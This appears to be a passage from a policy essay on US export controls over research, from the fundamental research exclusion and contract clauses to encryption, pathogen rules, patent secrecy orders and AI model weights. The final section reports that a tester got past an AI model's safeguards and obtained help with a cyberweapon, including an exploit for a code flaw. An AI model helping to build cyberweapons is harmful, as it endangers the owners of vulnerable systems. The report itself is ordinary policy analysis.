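The last row of the table appears to show a real tightening. Under the old rules, researchers who accepted government security controls could still share their results in any way those controls allowed. Suppose an agency can veto papers by the group improving the infrared sensor, but lets its members discuss their data with colleagues in Britain. Before 2016, an e-mail to one of those colleagues about their data would have fallen within the exclusion. On a literal reading of the current rule it does not, because the group is not free to publish. BIS did not present this as a substantive change. It took the new wording from a State Department draft at the request of seven commenters.

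The section on fundamental research has not changed since then, according to the text the Bureau of Industry and Security published in August 2026.

### Promises to keep it

Officials have repeatedly reaffirmed the directive, usually with a qualification. On 1 November 2001 Rice (2001), then President Bush's national security adviser, wrote to Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, that the directive "shall remain in effect", but only "in the interim", while the administration reviewed the export controls that affect basic research. Universities later cited her letter without that qualification, and the Congressional Research Service (2004) still described the directive as current policy.

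The Pentagon made a more detailed commitment in June 2008, and Under Secretary Ashton Carter strengthened it in May 2010. Carter wrote that classification was the only appropriate way to control fundamental research, and that the department would add no other restrictions unless a law, regulation or executive order required them. Staff were not to write research awards in ways that made them subject to export controls. Senior managers had to approve any exceptions. The department also had to keep restrictions on a company's contract from passing down to a university doing fundamental research for that company.

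Carter's definition was still narrower than the directive's. It covered basic research by universities or companies, but applied research only if a university did it on campus. The Pentagon had proposed the same split in 1986. Even campus work lost its protection if the contract recorded a restriction and the work was very likely to reveal the performance of military systems, or manufacturing methods unique and critical to defence.

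BIS reads the directive differently from many universities. In 2015, a commenter argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it funded. BIS called this "incorrect" and pointed to its own power over unclassified technology. Both positions fit the directive because its closing clause preserves restrictions based on statutes.

In a November 2018 notice, the Commerce Department asked the public which "emerging technologies" it should control and promised not to "expand jurisdiction" over things outside its rules, such as fundamental research. The notice quoted the pre-2016 definition of fundamental research, which still included the phrase "basic and applied research". This suggests that officials saw no difference between the old wording and the new. The lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady (2018), in *Long-Standing Policies on Fundamental Research Remain in Place*,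 warned that the government might limit foreign access to research by means other than export controls, as the bans on research partners have since done.

The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, judged in 2025 that the directive's framework has largely persisted. That judgement does not bind any agency the way Carter's memorandum bound the Pentagon.

### Terms in the contract

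A contract can take a project out of the fundamental research exclusion without anyone amending a regulation. The best-known example is a standard Pentagon term called Disclosure of Information, known in university contract offices as the "7000 clause". The 1991 version forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract unless an official approves in writing or the information is already public. The contractor must request approval at least 45 days before release and put a similar term in every subcontract. A university that signs the clause gives the Pentagon a veto over publication, so its results no longer count as fundamental research.

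In 2003 two university associations, the AAU and COGR, asked 20 universities, including MIT, Stanford, Texas A&M and the University of Cincinnati, to record such terms for about six months. They repeated the survey with the same 20 in the second half of 2007. Both surveys covered only federal money, including money that reached a university through a company. The figures come from the AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), and Hardy and McKeown (2008), in *Troublesome Clauses*.

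| | 2003–04 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive clauses | 138 | 180 |
| Limits on publication | 105 | 91 |
| of which the 7000 clause | 47 | 44 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Clauses on export controls | Not counted separately | 26 |
| Other limits | 4 | 37 |
| University accepted the clause as proposed | 40 | 38 |
| University negotiated different wording | 60 | 84 |
| University refused the award | 15 | 16 |
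| Still negotiating | 23 | 42 |

The associations concluded that matters had not improved, but their figures can also be read more mildly. Limits on publication and on foreign nationals became slightly less common, and the increase came entirely from newer kinds of clause. Of the clauses they had settled, universities accepted about 35% in the first survey and about 28% in the second, so they may have become better at resisting. The associations also said that a better reporting form and more experienced staff might explain part of the increase.

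Neither survey counted the total number of awards the universities received, so the share that carried these terms is unknown. In the first survey, two universities accounted for 16 of the 18 cases in which a university accepted the 7000 clause unchanged.

In 2003–04, 77 of the 138 restrictive clauses reached universities through companies working for the Pentagon rather than directly from the government. These companies often passed their own terms on to the universities, a practice Carter later tried to stop. In 2007–08, some restrictions also appeared in grants and cooperative agreements, which had rarely carried them before.

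Negotiations took more than three months in 22 of the 74 settled cases in the first survey. One university told its industrial partner before they applied that it would accept no limits on publication or foreign staff, but the award included both. The university spent seven months negotiating the publication term, and the Pentagon then insisted that no foreign nationals could work on the project.

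Restrictions could also arrive after work had begun. One university had been working for a year as a subcontractor to an information company, on terms it had negotiated, when the company passed on a request from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA wanted every publication to warn that it might contain export-controlled information. The university protested that its share of the work was fundamental research, and a second university on the project did the same.

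The second survey helped produce the Pentagon's 2008 policy, according to the AAU. The Pentagon has also revised the 7000 clause to let a university publish if the contracting officer finds in writing that the work is fundamental research. The 1991 version still appears in contracts, and the University of South Florida advises its administrators to have it removed or replaced.

### Labels short of secret

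Agencies have long marked some unclassified information "sensitive but unclassified", a label that had no single definition. One university in the second survey won an award from the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The terms of the award required project staff to supply fingerprints and personal details for background checks, and the university had to set up procedures for protecting the information, even though none of it was classified.

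In November 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to replace such labels with a single system, controlled unclassified information. An agency may now use the label only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it to protect the information. This made the system more orderly and gave each restriction a legal basis, as the directive's closing clause requires.

The label does not remove the exclusion by itself. Under the EAR, the exclusion depends on whether the researchers have accepted limits on publication or on who may take part. But export-controlled technical information is one of the label's categories, which makes the reasoning circular. Results need the label if they are export-controlled, and they are export-controlled if they are not fundamental research, so somebody has to first decide whether the research is fundamental.

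On Pentagon contracts, that person is often the contracting officer. *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, the University of Texas at El Paso's guidance for its staff, counts a project as restricted if it involves "covered defense information", roughly the Pentagon's version of the controlled label, and the officer has not certified in writing that the results come from fundamental research. The EAR requires no such certificate, so a professor whose work meets the legal test may still have to wait for an official's signature.

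### Exceptions to "published"

The separate exclusion for published information has been challenged more directly. In June 2015 the State Department proposed amending the ITAR to require government authorisation before anyone released technical data to the public. Data posted without permission would not count as public. The department said it was only clarifying an existing duty. The Justice Department had advised it in 1981 that such a requirement was presumptively unconstitutional for speakers with no direct connection to a foreign user.

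Thirty people or organisations objected to this provision in comments to BIS, which was consulting on a different set of rules and could do nothing about it. The State Department's draft also proposed its own standard for reviews before publication. A National Academies committee warned in *Export Controls* (2016) that this standard "would completely undermine the Fundamental Research Exclusion".

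The State Department left both provisions out of the rule it issued in June 2016 and said it would propose new versions later. In early 2026 the ITAR still had the older wording, which already requires approval for some kinds of release. The department dropped the clearer statement but kept its claim that people need permission.

BIS did create an exception to the rule that published technology is outside the EAR. In the 2016 rulemaking, it had cited that rule in answer to a commenter who called internet posting a "loophole". The 2018 Code of Federal Regulations has exceptions only for encryption software. In January 2020, when Commerce took over control of files like those Defense Distributed publishes, BIS added paragraph (c) to section 734.7, which keeps some gun-making files under control even after somebody has posted them online for anyone to download.

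The exception covers only files for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. An article about how the pistol works remains uncontrolled. BIS first applied the exception to one entry on its control list, as the 2024 Code of Federal Regulations shows, and added three more in April 2024.

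BIS drew the same line between ideas and working tools for encryption in the 1990s. The gun rule shows that BIS can remove a type of file from the published exclusion by adding a paragraph to its regulations. Encryption code has moved in the opposite direction since 2000, so the exclusion now covers most encryption code but not some gun files.

### What has narrowed

The legal test for fundamental research is nearly as broad as it was in the 1990s, and broader in places. The only important tightening is the change in how government security terms affect the test, and it matters only to projects that accept such terms. The gun-file paragraph narrows the other exclusion, but few university laboratories produce such files.

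A whole subject can lose protection while the directive stays the same, as happened with satellites. In the late 1990s Congress moved all satellites, including scientific ones, from Commerce to State Department control, which put them under the narrower ITAR exclusion. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001) described researchers declining to speak at conferences abroad and refusing visits from foreign colleagues. The government has since partly reversed the move. By 2016 the EAR covered spacecraft again, and a wider reform had moved many military items from the ITAR to the EAR.

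Contract terms have narrowed the range of research that meets the test. The strongest evidence is the 78 clauses that the two surveys found universities had accepted unchanged. These clauses show that such narrowing happened regularly at some universities, but not that it happened more often than in 1985.

When universities refused the 31 awards, the exclusion stayed intact, but they did not do the research under those contracts. The bans on Chinese partners might suspend the exclusion, although they are usually thought not to because researchers may still publish. The EAR's examples of security controls that suspend it include limits on participation by "non-U.S. citizens or other categories of persons". A grant that bars staff of listed universities could arguably count as such a limit, but the regulation does not settle the point.

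The claim of erosion is therefore a fair description of what some universities have to negotiate, but a weak description of the law. Finding out whether the exclusion covers less research than in 1985 would require comparing the share of university projects, by number and by money, whose researchers had accepted limits on publishing or on whom they could work with, measured the same way then and now. The task force said in 2004 that nobody had kept comparable records for earlier years.

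Old contracts could fill part of the gap. Researchers could compare the final terms of a sample of awards signed in the late 1980s with those of a sample from the 2020s, at the same universities and in the same fields. The final terms matter because universities negotiated away many of the clauses that sponsors proposed. Researchers would also have to count refused awards, which leave no signed contract. A rise in the share of restricted projects within fields such as optics and aerospace would show that the boundary had eroded, unless the share had risen only because universities now do more work for defence contractors. In that case, the same rule would be applying to a different mix of research.

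## Did restricting publication work, and what did it cost?

Contract terms and partner bans are hard to judge because no one knows how much harm they have prevented. Researchers have measured some of the drawbacks of controlling knowledge, but hardly any of the benefits. Most of their work concerns controls on products and laboratories, because governments have tried to stop so few papers. The NSABB, the American biosecurity board created in 2004, had assessed only six papers by May 2012, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *The rise and fall of bioterrorism research* (2012). Two of those were the bird flu studies.

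### Counting foreign encryption products

In 1996 a National Research Council committee, chaired by the former deputy secretary of state Kenneth Dam, concluded that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and on balance good. It still advised the government to relax its export controls gradually rather than abolish them, which suggests the members thought the controls were delaying the spread of encryption somewhat.

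The Commerce Department and the NSA studied the market that year and found that American software still dominated it. But they conceded that the controls might have discouraged American companies from making their general-purpose software more secure. Customers could not easily tell how strong a product's encryption was, so some chose a foreign program with an impressive label over an American one that looked weaker.

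Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, summarised both reports and then counted the encryption products foreign companies were selling. The team, based at George Washington University, posted requests on cryptography mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web. By May 1999 it had found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in the December 1997 version of the survey. At least 167 used ciphers that allowed longer keys than the Data Encryption Standard, the 56-bit American cipher then in common use. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the work.

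Bruce Schneier, whose textbook Phil Karn had tried to export on a disk, repeated the count 17 years later with two colleagues. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) listed 865 products, of which 304 were American, 546 were foreign and 15 were of unclear origin. The researchers asked readers of Schneier's blog for suggestions, then checked app stores and lists on Wikipedia. They saw no difference in quality between American and foreign products, since both commonly used the same published ciphers.

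Schneier and his colleagues wrote that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". A count of products can't establish that, because nobody knows how many foreign products there would have been without the restrictions. The controls may even have increased the number by protecting foreign companies from American competition. The fall from 805 foreign products to 546 after the United States relaxed its rules would fit that explanation, but Schneier's team attributed it to the internet, which lets people everywhere download the same programs, so the world needs fewer of them. Both totals are lower bounds, because neither team claimed to have found every product.

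Both surveys counted products without measuring how many people used them, so an obscure file-locking program counted as much as a web browser. That is a serious gap if the controls were aimed mainly at ordinary users. The case of Brokat, a German company that advisers to the President described in 1998, is more informative. Brokat entered internet banking by selling German banks stronger encryption than they could get in the Netscape and Microsoft browsers, and soon had half the European market. The controls had helped a foreign company enter the market, but they had also worked in the sense that the most popular browsers abroad still had weak encryption and banks had to go elsewhere for stronger encryption.

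None of this shows how much surveillance the delay made possible. That would require knowing which messages the NSA read in the 1990s only because their senders lacked strong encryption, and whether those messages mattered. The agency keeps such records secret, and even a historian with full access would have to guess what the targets would have used if American software had offered stronger encryption.

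### Weak keys that outlived the rules

One harm from the encryption rules could not be measured until 2015. In the 1990s, American companies could export most software only if its encryption was weak. Web software therefore included a strong mode and an "export-grade" mode with keys of at most 512 bits. The government lifted the restriction in 2000, but many programs kept the weak mode so they could still connect to old software.

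On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French institute INRIA had discovered with colleagues. An attacker who could intercept a connection between a browser and a website could ask the site for its export-grade key. Bugs made many browsers accept this weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic.

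Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), a University of Michigan team, scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still offered the weak mode, as did 9.6% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains. A week later, the share of trusted servers offering it had fallen to 6.5%, so many administrators had apparently needed only a warning. The team's list of popular sites still at risk at that point included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

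It cost researchers about $100 to crack one such key, which the NSA used for its public website, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). They could then insert their own content into the site, but they gained no access to the agency's internal network.

Logjam, an attack that researchers disclosed the same year, exploited export-grade encryption in a different way. Many secure connections rely on the method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, in which both sides use a large prime number that the server supplies. An attacker can do most of the computation for a given prime in advance, then quickly break each connection that uses it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports that a week of computing on one export-grade prime let the team break individual connections in about a minute. Of the 539,000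 secure sites the team scanned among the million most popular domains, 8.4% accepted export-grade primes, and two primes accounted for 92% of those sites.

These percentages measure exposure to an attack. A visitor was in danger only if the server and browser were both vulnerable and an attacker was on the network, and nobody knows how often that happened. The export rules are only partly to blame, since software developers had 15 years to remove the weak mode. Apache, a widely used web server program, introduced the most common of the weak primes in 2005, five years after the government had stopped requiring them. But the mode existed because of the rules, and people who weighed the rules' drawbacks in the 1990s probably didn't consider the security of the Senate's website in 2015.

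### Anthrax papers per million dollars

The best study in biology concerns laboratory security. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, which tightened control over who could handle the pathogens and toxins on the select agent list. Laboratories had to document how they stored, moved and guarded them. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* describes how Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used publication records to see what happened next. They published the results in May 2010.

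The researchers compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus published before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover, as a control. They counted papers, authors, new authors and links between institutions, and interviewed scientists in the field.

Research on Ebola and anthrax grew after 2002. More people published on them and more institutions worked together, contrary to critics' fears. Partnerships between American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola, but less common for anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

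The largest change was in the number of papers produced per million dollars of funding. For anthrax, the average fell from 17 before 2002 to three afterwards, Casman told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. For Ebola, it fell from 14 to six, according to Graber in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*.

Scientists blamed paperwork, guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that getting clearance for the most secure laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998, and that newcomers now waited six to nine months. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan, because the sample was in a German laboratory. *Pathogen Security*, a review of these rules, cites a warning by the scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the rules might hinder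 work on vaccines and treatments and so leave the country more vulnerable.

The fall in papers per dollar probably overstates the effect of the rules. The government greatly increased its spending on these pathogens at the same time, and a field that suddenly receives far more money usually produces less with each extra dollar. Some of that money must have gone into things that produce few papers, such as buildings and vaccine development. *Klebsiella* is a good control for authors leaving the field but a poor one for spending, because it attracted no comparable increase in biodefence money. The researchers also could not measure whether the security made theft and misuse harder, which was its purpose.

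The two laws governed who could hold a pathogen and how, but left scientists free to publish what they learned from it. The study's results therefore suggest how much time and paperwork the new grant rules for dangerous research might require, but not how much of a burden manuscript review would be. That burden would depend mainly on how many papers the review delayed and for how long.

### Scientists with Chinese partners

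Economists and sociologists have begun to study the scrutiny of ties with China that preceded the recent bans on research partners. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares American life scientists who had worked with partners in China with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere, before and after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. The output of those with partners in China fell relative to that of the others, especially when the researchers gave more weight to highly cited papers.

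The comparison is sensible because both groups were used to working across borders. But it can't fully separate the effects of the investigations from those of the pandemic, which cut off travel to China for longer than to most countries. Some of the decline may also be what officials wanted, since a scientist who drops a Chinese partner will publish fewer joint papers even if nothing else in the laboratory changes.

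In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues used the addresses on published papers to trace scientists of Chinese origin who moved from American institutions to Chinese ones, and found that the number had been rising steadily. They also surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin, and found fear and anxiety that led many to consider leaving or to avoid federal grants. However, Chinese universities were improving and recruiting hard over the same period, so scrutiny cannot explain all the departures. People who feel threatened may also be more likely to answer such a survey. The evidence shows that the scrutiny did harm, but it is too weak to estimate how many scientists left because of it.

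### Six thousand secret inventions

Patent secrecy orders have the longest series of annual figures of any control on knowledge. The Patent Office must issue an order whenever the head of an interested agency finds that national security requires it (Federal Register, 2025). Orders last a year, but agencies renew most of them. The Federation of American Scientists (2015), a think tank, obtains the annual totals through freedom of information requests.

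The number of secrecy orders in effect rose from 5,002 at the end of fiscal year 2007 to 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. The table gives more detail for some years, using figures from the federation and Aftergood in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. "Private inventors" here means people whose work the government had neither paid for nor acquired rights in. Officials call the orders on their inventions "John Doe" orders.

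| Fiscal year | Orders in effect | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Private share of new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 39 | 30% |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 48% |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 1% |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 0% |

Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, or about 11%, but the share varies too much from year to year for any single year to be typical. In fiscal 2025 the total number of orders rose again to 6,543, and private inventors received 18 new ones, according to *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion among patent specialists.

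Most orders therefore apply to government employees and contractors, many of whom could not have published freely anyway. Just over half of the new orders in those five years were of the type the Defense Department uses for export-controlled information, and a smaller number covered classified work. For these inventions, the secrecy order mostly stops the patent system from releasing information that another law already restricts.

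For private inventors, the secrecy order is the only restriction, and few can predict whether they will receive one. Agencies decide which patent applications to examine using a classified list of sensitive subjects. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that the latest version available to the public dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors may claim compensation, but the House committee that examined the system in 1980 called that right "more illusory than real".

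Nestor also doubts that the orders work as well as they used to. American law lets inventors disclose an invention publicly and still apply for a patent within a limited time, and a reform that took effect in 2013 widened this allowance, particularly for disclosures abroad. An order may therefore arrive after the idea is public, as George Davida's did in 1978.

The statistics don't show whether any of the 6,471 inventions would have helped an enemy. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders cannot tell what the orders cover. Agencies might renew an order for decades because it protects a valuable secret, or because renewing it is easier than reviewing it.

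### Harm that leaves no record

All these studies share a problem that better data would only partly solve. When a control succeeds, something does not happen, such as the building of a weapon, while the burdens it imposes appear in budgets, publication counts and complaints. A researcher who counts only what is visible will therefore tend to find burdens and no benefits.

Licensing records don't help much either. American officials refused very few deemed export applications, and Ron Fouchier got his licence. Refusals would be rare if the system were pointless, but also if it were very effective at deterring people with hopeless cases from applying. Critics can still reasonably ask why anyone should wait for a permit that is almost always granted.

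The NSA's figures on its voluntary review of cryptography papers cover only the papers that authors chose to submit. The records also omit any scientist who abandoned a sensitive subject to avoid the paperwork, so they understate the harm to research by an unknown amount.

Events since publication are weak evidence of whether publishing was dangerous. The H5N1 papers have been in print since 2012, and nobody has reported an attack based on them. This is mildly reassuring, but biological attacks are so rare that a decade without one would be likely even if the papers had made an attack easier. Similarly, no country is known to have built a bomb from the 1979 hydrogen bomb article, but a country that had done so would have had no reason to say so.

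One Cold War figure came from the Soviets themselves, an estimate of how much research time they had saved by using information from conferences. A few more such records from the archives of governments that tried to collect foreign science would be more useful than another survey of universities, although they would cover only the knowledge those governments obtained.

### What the controls could delay

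The evidence that controls delayed adoption is strongest for products that most people got from a few American companies. Experts abroad had strong encryption throughout the 1990s, and anyone willing to install PGP could use it. But most people used the browser they were given, and outside the United States that browser usually had weak encryption until the rules changed in 2000. The controls probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users by several years. They also cost American companies business, which went to competitors such as Brokat, and left behind weak encryption modes that survived for another 15 years.

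Controls achieved much less once the knowledge was in print. PGP left the country as a book, the hydrogen bomb secret reached the newspapers despite an injunction, and the NSABB withdrew its recommendation to redact the H5N1 papers. These are a few famous cases, and they may leave out successful restrictions that went unnoticed. Still, they fit the expectation that a government cannot recall information that thousands of people can copy.

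Researchers know least about the skills that people learn at the bench. The Corson panel thought these mattered most, and the deemed export rule and the bans on Chinese partners are partly attempts to control them. Counting products and papers cannot test whether the panel was right, because a skill may pass from one laboratory to another without appearing in either. A better study would compare what foreign laboratories could do before and after a student or visitor returned from an American group, in fields where everyone had the same published method. If the laboratories that hired returning students or visitors moved ahead only in fields that depend on practical skill, the panel would have been right about the importance of bench skills, and officials would have a reason to control access to a few laboratories while leaving papers alone.

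## AI models under export control

The practical skill that the Corson panel wanted to protect usually travels with people. Much of the equivalent for an AI model is contained in a file of weights. A developer may train a model for months on thousands of chips, but anyone who obtains the weights can run it without knowing how it was trained. The developer can also let customers use the model over the internet without giving anyone a copy. American officials tried to control copies of the strongest models in January 2025 and the use of two particular models in June 2026. In November 2026 they turned to the chips that let foreign companies rent computing power.

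### Weights on the control list

The Biden administration issued the first of these measures, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in its last days in office. Usually called the AI diffusion rule, it required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips and some model weights. A new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless an exemption applied.

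Developers estimate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. BIS gave the example of a single layer with N weights. Running one training example through it takes about 2N operations, and working backwards to adjust the weights takes 4N, so training on D examples takes 6ND. By the same arithmetic, a language model with a trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion examples (words or fragments of words).

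An exporter could expect BIS to approve sending listed weights to 18 partner countries, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and to refuse almost everywhere else. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions, though not at sites in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS also claimed control over weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to American rules.

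BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. The design and supporting code are often public or easy to copy, while training the weights takes thousands of advanced chips, which BIS was also restricting. Someone with the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily than an ordinary customer can. A leak could not be undone, since thieves could copy the file and send it anywhere.

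BIS used the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a stand-in for a model's ability, arguing that more computing generally produces a better model. It also argued that developers fix a computing budget before they start, so they would know in advance whether the rule applied. BIS did not control models below the threshold because companies around the world already stored them and foreign developers made similar ones.

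A developer might have avoided the threshold by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, BIS therefore required the developer to count the operations used to generate that data toward the threshold. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too.

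The rule added no restrictions on using a model through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. BIS wanted people abroad to benefit from the strongest models while the weights stayed in secure places. The rule also exempted foreign employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country from the new deemed export requirement, so a German engineer in California could keep working with her employer's weights.

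### Why published weights stayed free

Entry 4E091 did not control weights that were "published" under section 734.7 of the EAR, the same test that applies to journal articles. Modified versions of published models stayed exempt unless the extra training was very large. BIS also exempted models with unpublished weights if they took less computing than a developer would need to match the best published model.

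BIS did not control published weights, partly because it knew of no open-weight model that had passed 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open weights. Small companies used them to build products such as translation tools, and independent researchers used them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, reasoning that there was little point in stealing one when a better model was free to download.

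The exemption depended on whether a developer published the model's weights, not on whether it trained the model for research. The entry did not cover a commercial chatbot whose weights a company had posted, but it did cover a model of the same size that a university consortium trained for pure science and described in a published paper, if the consortium kept the weights private. The consortium might have relied on the fundamental research exclusion, but only if it meant to release the weights later.

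The rule therefore did not control the most widely distributed models, even though a foreign army could easily download them. A developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could lawfully have posted them online for everyone. American law had produced the same paradox with the H5N1 papers.

The rule had a reasonable basis, since a licence achieves little if the buyer can get something equally good elsewhere. But it depended on open models staying behind. If a developer had published the weights of a model as strong as the best closed models, the rule would have exempted both that model and its closed rivals. BIS would then have had no control over weights just when the most capable ones were easiest to get.

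On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Industry and allied governments had protested, and Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation. BIS did not remove entry 4E091 from the regulations until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though many accounts call the 2025 announcement the rescission.

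Dropping entry 4E091 did not put open weights under control, because its notes had only applied the EAR's general exclusion for published technology and software. BIS could still narrow that exclusion by adding a paragraph, as it did for files for 3D-printing guns.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released both models only days earlier. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the letter threatened prosecution. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

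Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign. Within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These letters take effect immediately, and the government does not normally publish them. Commerce had often sent them to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about named Chinese customers who might be involved in weapons work. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the method was familiar but the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

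The two sides disagreed about what had prompted it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained help with a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow way round the safeguards that exposed a few minor flaws. It said the government already knew about these flaws and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's account of the dispute, reports that the partner was said to be Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.

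Other reports suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had used Mythos. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), that account came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that February and the company was fighting the decision in court.

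The government eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included major American companies and government agencies. The new terms also covered deemed exports, so those organisations could apparently let their foreign employees use the model.

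Commerce lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to report malicious use, search for weaknesses in its own security and work with the government on future launches. Commerce's AI laboratory tested a new safety filter. Export law does not normally require any of these things, so the order worked mainly as leverage in a negotiation over safety. Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations approved by the White House.

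The Anthropic letter went through much less review than the diffusion rule. In 2025 BIS said it had spent a year studying the problem with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no such interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The law also does not require BIS to ask for public comments before it issues an ordinary export rule, but an ordinary rule is public and applies to every company in the same position.

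### The powers Lutnick cited

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, Section 744.22 of the EAR, concerns military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The second, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

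The first provision fits the order badly. Lutnick restricted every foreign national, a Canadian nurse as well as a Russian intelligence officer, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. On 18 June, members of the House asked about this authority in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) and called the order a significant new application of export controls to AI.

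The emerging-technology provision is a closer fit, because Fable and Mythos were new and Commerce thought they were dangerous. But it authorises controls on exports, so Commerce still had to show that using a model counts as receiving it.

### What a user receives

Rozenshtein sets out three things that Commerce might have been treating as the export.

The weights are the simplest candidate for the controlled item. Sending them abroad would be an ordinary export, and letting a foreign engineer in the United States work with them would probably be a deemed export. But the weights stay on Anthropic's computers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would affect some of the company's staff and almost none of its users. Such a control could also shut out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the flaws in its safeguards that had alarmed the government.

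Commerce could instead treat a model's dangerous answers as exports. Under the EAR, technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which breaks into computers, and systems for delivering it. If a model gave a foreign user detailed instructions for making such software, the answer might be controlled technology.

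This theory covers only particular answers, though, and most users never ask for them. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick named the two models, not any category of answer, and did not say which controlled items their answers would help to make. The list also exempts "vulnerability disclosure", which roughly means sharing information about security flaws with people who can fix them. According to Steptoe, the reported breach made the model identify flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The exemption might well cover finding a flaw for the code's owner, but it might not cover showing a stranger how to exploit it.

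The order makes the most sense under the broadest theory, which treats any use of the model as an export, but that theory is also the hardest to reconcile with BIS's earlier positions.

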